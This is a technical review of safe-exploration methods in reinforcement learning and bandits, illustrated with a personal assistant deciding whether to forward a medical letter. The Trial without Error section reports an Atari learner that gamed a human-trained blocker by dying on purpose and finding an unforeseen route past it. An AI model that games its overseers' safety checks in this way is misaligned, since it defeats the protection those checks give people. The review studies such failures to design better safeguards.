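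GoOSE is an add-on to a planner that does not account for safety. It keeps a pessimistic set of actions that are almost certainly safe and an optimistic set of actions that might be. Suppose the planner suggests delivering a present to a relative. If the delivery is in the pessimistic set, the assistant goes ahead. If it is only in the optimistic set, the assistant first tries safe actions that help show whether the delivery is safe, such as orders to the house. If it is in neither set, the planner has to suggest something else. The assistant needs to find out exactly how much the user dislikes greetings only if the planner suggests sending one or the answer would help to settle another suggestion. Turchetta and colleagues report that GoOSE needed significantly less data than earlier methods in their experiments, with the same worst-case guarantees.

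### A limit on the total or on every action

SafeOpt applies its threshold to each action. A business might care more about its total income. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The learner has a default action with average reward μ₀, and after every round t its total expected reward must satisfy

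total so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where α is 0.1 for this company. The difference between the two sides is a budget for experiments. If the default action earns 1 point, each use of it adds 0.1 to the budget, and a worthless experiment takes away 0.9. Nine ordinary errands therefore pay for one that achieves nothing.

A single bad action is thus allowed if enough good ones came before it. Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst an experiment can do on average is earn nothing. Forwarding the medical letter loses the user 200 points, but the same rule would allow it once after 2,009 ordinary errands.

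The caution itself is fairly cheap. With K alternatives to the default, the regret over T rounds is at most about

√(KT) + K / (αμ₀),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is what an ordinary learner would lose anyway. With four alternatives, a default worth 0.5, an α of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the terms are 200 and 80. A naive learner that saves up its whole budget before it experiments has a worst-case regret of about 4,000 on the same scale. Wu and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid an extra loss of roughly the size of the second term in the worst case.

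*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to actions that share attributes. It notes that long experience with a default policy may reveal that policy's reward very accurately without revealing how much weight the user gives each attribute, as with the traveller who kept taking the middle route. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule under which the reward in every round must be at least 1 − α times the default's, so good past rounds can no longer make up for a bad action.

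Safe linear bandits also apply their limit to every round. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) considers a learner whose safety limit depends on the same unknown weights as its reward. The learner starts with random actions small enough to be safe for any weights within a stated range, and uses the results to narrow down the plausible weights. It then considers only actions that are safe under all the plausible weights, and chooses the one that could earn the highest reward. This method suits a spending limit, because an assistant can begin with very small purchases, but it does not suit forwarding the letter, which can't be done on a smaller scale first.

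The regret depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between the limit and what the best safe action uses. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, regret grows as √T, as it would without the safety limit. If the gap is zero or unknown, the guarantee weakens to T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 points instead of 1,000. When the best action lies exactly on the limit, a learner that keeps a safety margin has to choose a worse action, and the margin shrinks only as it learns. Amani and colleagues left open whether another method could improve on T^(2/3).

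### Averages and actual costs

The limit of Amani and colleagues applies to an action's expected cost, so an unlucky outcome can still exceed it. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs. Their main example is a drug whose dose scales both its benefit and its side effects, including how much the side effects vary. The learner picks a dose for which

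scale × (expected cost at full dose + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit,

where κ describes how variable the cost is and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit.

The same rule could govern a weekly shopping order with a limit of £50. Suppose the cost of the full order is normally distributed, with a mean of £40 and a standard deviation of £20. A rule that limits only the expected cost would allow the full order, although it would exceed £50 in about 31% of weeks. With δ at 5%, the stricter rule adds a margin of about £49 to the £40, so it allows only 56% of the order. The learner also has to estimate the expected cost as it goes, so it orders even less at first. Its regret still grows only as d√T for d weights, ignoring logarithms.

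The guarantee applies to each round separately, so with a 5% risk each week it would still permit two or three overspends a year on average. The method needs no list of known-safe actions, because a dose of zero costs nothing in this model, though it also provides no information.

### Starting from a cautious policy

In a task with many steps, the learner needs a whole policy to fall back on, a rule for what to do in every situation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy learned from old data or in a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, sets a fixed limit on the total harm in each episode. Before each step, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm from taking the step and then following the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 4, SOOPER takes a step with a forecast of 5, but switches to the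 cautious policy if the forecast is 7.

SOOPER plans in a simulation that ends whenever the agent would switch to the cautious policy, and it uses a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect from then on. The planner therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode. They tested the method in simulation and on real hardware.

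In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample many possible models of the world and accept a plan only if it satisfies the limit in all of them. Their proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and the number of samples this takes depends heavily on how far the truth may be from the designer's initial model. For a 1% chance of failure and a world described by a single number, their formula requires at least 412 samples if the bound on this distance is 3, and about 300 million if it is 6. They found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the proof does not apply with so few.

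Both methods assume that a safe policy is already available. Vignola and colleagues write that without prior knowledge, safe exploration is generally not a well-posed problem, because there would be no way to certify the first policy as safe.

### Where the numbers come from

SafeOpt's promise is only as good as the designer's numbers. Besides L, the proof needs a bound B on the norm of the user's reward function, which measures how complicated the function is by the standards of the chosen kernel. This bound helps determine how wide the confidence intervals must be. In the original theorem, an interval extends √β standard deviations to either side of the estimate, with

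β = 2B + 300γ · (ln(t/δ))³,

where γ measures how much t trials can reveal. Even if B is 0 and γ is only 1, ten trials and a 1% chance of failure give intervals of more than 300 standard deviations on either side. With intervals that wide, the safe set would hardly ever grow.

Programmers therefore often choose a convenient multiple instead, such as two or three standard deviations. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects safety by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. With two standard deviations, it took at least one unsafe action in 2,862 runs. With a newer, tighter formula that is still valid, and the function's true norm, it took no unsafe actions. When they used the same formula with a norm of 2.5 instead of the true 10, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the formula was supposed to allow about 100.

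Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound on the norm from the kind of knowledge practitioners have. Guessing a very large bound makes the intervals so wide that the learner can't explore further.

Their own method, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety test. If the user reports a score y for action a, and reports are never wrong by more than E, action b is safe when

y − E − L · d(a, b) ≥ h.

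If L and E are right, every action LoSBO tries is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which safe action to try next, so an error in it can slow the search but not make it unsafe. The drawback is that there is no proof that LoSBO will explore enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that in some unusual cases it won't, though they saw no such cases in their experiments.

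Other papers have also moved away from the norm. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume only a safe starting point, a Lipschitz constant and noise of limited spread. In simulations of a rover on maps of Martian terrain, their method found nearly three times as many safe places as one based on Gaussian processes, without entering an unsafe place. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the safety limit, but it only keeps the rate of violations below a level the designer chooses, which can't be zero.

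L still has to be known or estimated. Murali and colleagues consider it easier to estimate from data than the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating it takes trials, which would themselves have to be safe. An engineer may know how fast the slope of a hillside can change, but a user's opinions can change abruptly between similar actions. For example, forwarding a recipe to the user's brother might score 1 and forwarding a medical letter −200, even though the two actions differ only in the attribute "reveals something private". L would then have to be at least 201 per attribute, and a reminder worth 3 points could never be used to certify any other action as safe.

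The designer could instead count privacy as a hundred steps and other attributes as one. The assistant could then learn about presents and greetings while staying away from private letters. But the designer would have to know beforehand that the user may care enormously about privacy, which is part of what the assistant was supposed to learn. If the designer's distances differ from the user's, the assistant may treat a harmful action as close to a safe one, and the proof no longer guarantees safety.

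The approach therefore works well for amounts, such as spending or the number of messages a day, where small steps have small effects. For a few attributes with potentially drastic effects, the designer can set wide margins for every user, and the assistant can ask before crossing them. The approach is least useful when a user would object strongly because of something nobody thought to list.

### Limits that nobody can write down

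All these methods also need a definition of what is unsafe, or at least a score for it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that even for driving, it is hard to write a rule that covers every aggressive lane change or risky overtaking, and that people disagree about what is safe. Their method learns the limit from a person who watches recordings of the system's behaviour and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, and as safe otherwise.

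The learner gives every moment in a segment the segment's label, then treats a kind of moment as unsafe if more than half of its labels are unsafe. If the assistant's reminders appeared in six evenings labelled unsafe and four labelled safe, the learner would treat reminders as unsafe, even though the person had objected to something else each time. It can't mistake an unsafe kind of moment for a safe one if the person never overlooks an unsafe moment and the recordings cover every kind of moment. Shorter segments reduce false alarms but take the person more time to label.

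The system therefore errs on the side of caution, but it gets labels only after it has acted. A private assistant, for example, would already have sent the first evening's emails by the time the labels arrived. Because the system has no learned limit to obey in the first round, it needs a simulator, old recordings or a known-safe policy to get through that round without harm.

### When doing nothing is not safe

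Inaction can serve as the known-safe action when doing nothing is harmless, as with an optional present. But if the assistant holds back a message about tomorrow's hospital appointment because it can't certify that forwarding it is safe, the user misses the appointment. Under a score threshold that applies only to actions, this would not count as a violation.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, study physical tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a drone. In these tasks, doing nothing leads to failure, and some states make failure unavoidable. The researchers first train a safety policy in simulation to keep the system out of such states. A second policy then explores, and the safety policy takes over when its chances of preventing a failure begin to look poor. This method led to far fewer failures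 than ordinary learning, but it has not been proven safe.

The system has to switch to the safety policy while that policy can still succeed, so it must judge how much time is left as well as how risky its next action is. For the hospital message, the safety policy could be to show it to the user at once, which works only if the user is likely to see it before the appointment. If the user is on a long flight, the assistant has no known-safe action and has to compare the harm of forwarding the message with the harm of keeping it.

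## Learning about harmful actions without taking them

An assistant that only takes small steps from known-safe actions would never learn how the user feels about forwarding a medical letter, but the user could tell it, and so could many other people. An assistant can learn such things by describing actions and asking people to judge them, by letting someone stop its actions just before they happen, or by starting work with examples and statistics from other people.

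### Imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. The system first learns from recordings of earlier behaviour to predict what each action leads to. It then invents behaviour and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It trains several neural networks on these labels to predict the user's verdict on any situation. The agent starts acting only when the user is satisfied with what the networks have learned.

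Labels for most imaginable behaviour would teach the system very little, so ReQueST searches for behaviour that meets one of four criteria:

- The networks disagree about it most, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- The networks give it the highest score, so the user can catch behaviour that the system wrongly expects to please.
- The networks give it the lowest score, which adds examples of danger that ordinary recordings rarely contain.
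- It differs most from everything the user has labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know.

Assistants that ask only when in doubt can miss mistakes they are confident about. Asking about the highest-scoring behaviour addresses this weakness. If the assistant were wrongly certain that the user would love to have the letter forwarded, it would ask about forwarding the letter.

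In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. The first examples all led up and to the right towards the goal, so ReQueST initially gave higher scores to positions further in that direction. Its highest-scoring imagined positions were therefore in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent had moved. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used labels only for places the agent had been, learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

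This test suited ReQueST unusually well. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it afterwards. When it started in the same place both times, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Generating hypothetical positions was also easy, because the researchers had programmed the rules of movement into the system and each question was about a single jump to a point on the map.

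In a car racing game, the system had to generate images, and the user could not make sense of them when the system was free to invent anything. It did best when it could show only what was possible according to its prediction model. That model had learned from random driving, which can itself be dangerous, so Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of careful people instead.

### Apples near a cliff

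Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this in a 3D game where a player collects apples and can fall off the edge of the arena. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena as thoroughly and safely as they could. The system used about ten million frames of their play to learn to generate video of what a player would see. Contractors then spent ten hours judging 700 generated clips, drawing a curve for each to show how well things were going at every moment.

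The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard trial-and-error learner ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe, so the system needed no examples of falls to learn to avoid them.

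The contractors could judge only what the system could show them. Of the first 500 clips, only about ten showed anyone eating an apple. When contractors gave simple labels instead of curves, the agent barely learned to eat one. Even with the curves, it relied on the researchers' handwritten bonus for eating apples.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers give no warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, and recordings from careful people will not show what happens next. Forwarding a letter is similar, though a language model can describe the action without having seen it happen. The user then judges the description, and may approve "forward the letter to your brother" without remembering what is in the letter's last paragraph.

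### Blocking actions before they happen

A person can watch the learner act and block dangerous actions before they happen, rather than judging imagined ones. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person replace each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty for attempting it. An action counted as catastrophic if the person considered it unacceptable under any circumstances, so nobody had to write a definition. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and permanently took over the blocking.

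The researchers tested this on Atari games, which they watched for about four and a half hours at reduced speed. Without blocking, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where the player had to avoid shooting its own shields.

Penalties alone did not stop a learner from attempting the forbidden move. After it had mastered Pong, it still tried the move about once every hundred episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choices. They concluded that the network kept forgetting a danger it had not encountered for a while, so the blocker has to stay on.

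The blocker failed in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment let the learner repeat an easy level and earn more points. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The blocker's training data contained nothing similar, and the death rate rose almost to its level without a blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the network. This reduced deaths to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without a blocker.

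Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

watching time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had improved, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the beginning, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days, so a blocker takes longer to train when the learner is safer.

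If a household user takes ten seconds to check each draft email, and one draft in a thousand is unacceptable, collecting 120 bad examples would take 333 hours. The rule "keep away from the bottom of the screen" is also much simpler than anybody's sense of privacy. But email can usually wait, and Saunders and colleagues suggest holding back any unfamiliar action until a person has checked it, which would spare the user from checking the familiar ones.

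Robotics researchers have since built on human intervention in several ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, so it can learn from the intervention even if the person's correction is clumsy. In most of this work, someone still has to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent, alongside the robot's main policy, to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over if both agents get it wrong.

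### Approval in unfamiliar places

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, reduced how much a human had to watch the agent by having it ask for approval. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent proposes two actions and waits for its human "parent" to choose one, accept either or reject both. It asks less often as the surroundings become familiar, using the same kind of rule that Kazantzidis and colleagues later used for their robot. It also records short clips of its behaviour for the parent to compare afterwards. The agent learns to copy the choices the parent preferred, which avoids a separate stage of experimenting with a learned reward.

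Frye and Feige tested four versions on the island grid where a robot must avoid the water. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Method | Deaths in training | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Both, asking less readily | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Both, asking more readily | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth versions needed about fifty answers each. The robot died 47 times when the answers came after the action, but usually survived all of training when they came before it. However, a program with perfect knowledge of the island played the parent, so the test gives little evidence about parents who overlook a danger.

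An agent that does only what its parent approves might never become better than the parent. Frye and Feige therefore show the parent gradually longer clips, so that it can approve a step whose benefit appears only later. In a gardening task, the parent's routine watered about two plants per episode, while the agent came close to the best possible result after 4,000 comparisons.

### Examples from a teacher

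A teacher can also explain what is off limits before the assistant starts work. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, studied a film recommender for families. In a teaching phase, it proposes recommendations and a teacher marks them as allowed or forbidden. Nobody sees the films at this stage, so mistakes do no harm. Afterwards the recommender serves real users and chooses whatever scores highest on

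σ × expected rating + (1 − σ) × expected approval by the teacher,

where the designer sets σ between 0 and 1. The table shows how many of 50,000 simulated recommendations broke the teacher's rules.

| Weight on ratings (σ) | After 5,000 examples | After 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 258 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 646 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 3,045 | 2,417 |
| 1 | 24,155 | 27,654 |

Extra examples help much less when ratings have a large weight, because a high enough expected rating can outweigh the rule against a film. The recommender also gets no feedback about the rules after the teaching ends, so any errors in what it learned remain.

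The rules in this test fit in a table of seven age groups by ten genres. A parent could fill in the 70 cells in a few minutes, but the recommender still made 177 mistakes after 5,000 examples. Teaching by example makes sense only for standards that are harder to write down than these.

In the teaching phase, random proposals worked better than Thompson sampling. After 100,000 examples and with σ at 0, the recommender broke no rules when taught with random proposals, but 489 when taught with Thompson sampling. This is probably because Thompson sampling soon avoids forbidden films, so the recommender learns little about where the boundary is. A learner should make many mistakes while they are harmless, for the same reason that the Pong blocker needed examples of attempted catastrophes.

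### Starting from what other people want

Other users' preferences can give the assistant a prior, which is an estimate of what a new user wants before that user has said anything. In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated household assistant on 1,000 invented users with different ideas about where things belong. It then put objects away for new users, who corrected its mistakes. The pretrained model put 77% of objects in the right place when there were five objects and five places, and 41% when there were 25 of each. An assistant without this pretraining did worse at first in every setting, and in larger settings it had still not caught up after 20 rounds of tidying.

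A language model can provide a prior even when there are no earlier users. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model how a person would trade off the factors in a choice, such as how much a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. They convert the answers into weights and update them as the person makes real choices. They tested this on seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the system saw any of a person's choices, its predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than with an uninformed prior. By one measure of prediction quality, the language model's answers helped as much as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 other people.

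On most of the datasets, the prior was almost as useful when the model had no information about the individual, so most of its value came from information about what people generally want. That information is less helpful for people whose preferences differ.

### Users whom the prior does not fit

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes that a reward model which ignores differences between users in effect models a single user with average preferences. If 70% of people prefer one of two replies, such a model ranks that reply higher for everyone and is wrong for the other 30%.

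A system that keeps learning about each user can correct this, but it takes time. Suppose earlier users scored surprise presents sent straight to their relatives at about +2, and the assistant believes most people are within half a point of this. A new user would score them at −2, and each of their replies is typically off by one point. The standard calculation gives the prior the same weight as 1/0.5² = 4 replies, so the assistant sends four unwanted presents before its estimate falls to zero. An assistant with no prior would have started at zero and could have asked first.

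If five users in a hundred are like this, the prior means the other 95 are each asked one fewer question, but it also causes 20 unwanted presents. The same five people suffer all of these mistakes, even though the trade-off may look good when averaged over all users.

The result depends heavily on how narrow the prior is. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range for each of its answers, and found they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly. If the assistant's half-point range were 16 times narrower, the prior would carry as much weight as 1,024 replies instead of four, so the user would have to complain about 1,024 presents.

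Dividing people into groups can help a great deal. Suppose the assistant knows that 95% of people like such presents and 5% dislike them just as strongly, with the same half-point spread in each group. After one complaint of −2, the odds are about 32 to 1 that the new user belongs to the minority, so one unwanted present is enough. This approach works only if the minority appears in the earlier data.

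*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses a prior made up of several such groups for an AI tutor with six teaching styles. The tutor learns the groups from students who have already finished, and each new student chooses between two answers to each of 24 questions. Compared with random pairs of styles, this removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret. In one of the three test populations, every simulated student had two personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists, and the benefit was about the same. This is encouraging for people with unusual tastes, although an average over a population can still hide a few who did badly. The tutor starts with no data, so its first students benefit less than later ones.

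Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, also build priors from groups found among earlier users, but their model then adapts to each new person separately. In a field deployment, people who received the model's recommendations showed a larger change in how often they answered correctly than people who received random ones.

There is still little direct evidence about users with unusual preferences, because most studies report averages. Newman and colleagues raise the problem in their ethics statement and rely on quick adaptation to solve it. When they suddenly changed their simulated users' preferences, their method lost less accuracy than the alternatives, but in the largest setting it then recovered more slowly than a large neural network that kept training. Lee and colleagues' result, described earlier, is less reassuring, since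 accuracy dropped for new users in a very diverse simulated population.

A prior can also become harmful as data accumulate. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026), a prior built from a language model's content-based estimates raised the click rate by 7.8% for comments shown 10 to 49 times, but lowered it by 4.2% for comments shown at least 200 times. The paper suggests that the prior was better at identifying what a comment was about than at predicting clicks.

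A reward model trained only on one user's data can serve that user worse than one trained on everyone's. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a reward model trained on the whole population was no better than random at choosing among replies in one task, but in another task, models trained separately for each user did even worse than the population model.

An assistant can also use the prior to decide what to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses correlations between preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. Its system matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for one trained by reinforcement learning, and needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions. It also infers preferences it has never asked about, so someone who likes detail but hates worked examples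 may be given worked examples anyway. For a medical letter, the assistant could use the prior only to put the question about privacy near the top of its list, and wait for the answer before forwarding anything. If the prior is wrong about this user, they then lose only a few seconds answering the question.

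## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Someone who receives four unwanted presents can complain, and good service can make up for the nuisance. But when a loss is permanent, a learner may have no safe way to find out what it should do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

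Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per round for 1,000 rounds and Hell gives none. A learner that picks the left-hand action with probability p loses 1,000(1 − p) points on average if that action leads to Heaven, and 1,000p if it leads to Hell. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is 500 or more. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the learner's first choice determines all its rewards, and it must make that choice before it gets any feedback.

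Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a situation like Hell a trap. Kosoy notes that learners with very general guarantees of low regret enter every trap they encounter, because their random experiments eventually include the action that leads into it.

### What a learner would have to know

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that no error is permanent, for example because the learner returns to its starting point after every episode or can get from any situation to any other. Some papers instead judge a learner only on how well it acts from the situation it has reached. By that standard, a learner performs perfectly even if a mistake has trapped it in a bad situation where nothing it does makes any difference.

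If permanent errors are possible, the learner needs some other source of information. Researchers have assumed at least one of the following:

- The learner knows in advance exactly which actions are off limits.
- It has a safe fallback, like SafeOpt's known-safe actions. Liaw and Plaut point out that many of these methods also assume that a single violation can do only limited harm and that the fallback is safe by a known margin.
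- It can ask a mentor.
- Similar situations call for similar actions, so what it learns in one situation helps in others.

A mentor is of limited use without the last assumption. No two letters are exactly alike, so an assistant that can't apply the user's answer about one letter to the next has to ask about every letter.

### A mentor and a sense of similarity

Plaut and colleagues' model uses both a mentor and similarity between situations. The aim is to make the total risk of catastrophe, not just the average, approach zero. In each round the learner sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a), which the learner never sees, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the learner takes action a in situation x.

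The similarity assumption is called local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance. If L is 0.1 and two letters are 0.02 apart, treating the second as the mentor treated the first adds at most 0.2 percentage points.

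The learner doesn't need to know L, only how far a new situation is from earlier ones. But the assumption depends on how the distances are defined. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The designer therefore faces the same difficulty as with SafeOpt, where somebody had to know in advance that medical letters should be placed far from recipes.

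### Many tiny risks

A mentor and local generalisation may not prevent a catastrophe if the learner asks few questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other is safe at the section's edges but has a small risk in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the adversary can choose which action is always safe separately for each section without breaking local generalisation. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about its neighbours.

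Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of getting through all the rounds is less than 1 in 70,000.

The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully. With only 1,000, the learner could ask once in each. With a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that a learner that was always wrong would still have at least a 60% chance of survival.

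### Asking when there is no similar precedent

The mentor in that proof follows no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn. One version requires that the class have a finite VC dimension and that situations not cluster too heavily in one place. A user who forwards everything below some level of sensitivity would qualify, because a class of cutoffs has a VC dimension of 1.

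Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and works as follows:

1. With a fixed small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is too different, it asks. If not, it acts.

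The weights limit how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the search for a precedent limits the risk from each disagreement. With one numerical attribute, a million rounds and an L of 1, the learner disagrees about 100 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each disagreement adds a risk of at most 0.01%, so the total added risk is at most about 1%.

Searching for a precedent also offers some protection when the assistant is confident but wrong, because the distance between the new case and the precedent doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence. An assistant that is certain the user wants a medical letter forwarded would still have to find a similar letter that the user had already forwarded.

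However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attributes grows. The table again ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numerical attributes | Added risk over a million rounds | Share of those rounds with a question | Rounds needed to bring that share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10⁴² |

These are upper limits, and a learner might do far better in practice. But with ten attributes that can take any value, such as an amount of money or a time of day, the theorem gives no useful guarantee within a human lifetime. Ten yes/no attributes are much easier, because the assistant could ask once about each of the 1,024 combinations.

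### When one action changes everything that follows

The 2024 model includes only catastrophes, so the assistant gets no reward for being useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and let actions permanently change which situations come later. They compare a run by the mentor with a separate run by the learner from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret grows every round after that.

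The proof splits this regret into the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the learner's own situations. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough limits both. Because the algorithm receives no information about payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore apply the guarantee to a payoff function built from the probabilities of moving between situations, which limits how far the learner drifts from the mentor's path.

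The reward lost over T rounds is at most (T + 1) times the bound on the total added risk of catastrophe. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limits the loss over a million rounds to about 32,000 points with one attribute and about 530,000 with ten.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They expect an initial set of recorded examples would reduce the number of questions considerably.

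### Learning with nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner can hold back and earn 0, or act and earn at most 1 while risking an unlimited loss. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and it knows how far each new situation is from the familiar ones. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance.

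One of the two impossibility results concerns the learner described earlier, which always acts in the first round and has infinite expected regret. If acting earns 1 − L · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from what is familiar, this learner loses at least L · ‖x‖ − 1 in that round compared with the better choice. The average loss is therefore infinite whenever the average distance is infinite. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds before acting blindly doesn't help.

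The other result shows that caution can fail as well. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units from any familiar one, and L is 1. In one world, acting always earns 1 point, so a learner that never acts misses 1,000 points. In another, acting earns 1 − 1,000, so a single attempt loses 999. As in Heaven or Hell, the learner can't tell which world it is in until it acts. If both worlds are equally likely, even the best strategy scores about 500 points less on average than a learner that knew which world it was in.

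Between these extremes, the learner can experiment where a mistake would be bad but not ruinous. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm defines a trusted region around familiar inputs, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and divides it into small cubes. It acts in each cube and averages the rewards, but permanently stops acting there once even an optimistic estimate of the cube's average reward is negative. It never acts outside the region.

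The name "trusted region" may make the method sound safer than it is. For 10,000 rounds the radius is about 9.2, whatever L is. If L is 50, one action inside the region can lose about 460 points, more than twice the harm of forwarding the medical letter. The region also grows with the number of rounds, so a learner that expects a longer run takes larger risks, whereas the learner with a mentor demands closer precedents. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a long enough run can make up for any mistake, which isn't true of a death or a betrayed confidence.

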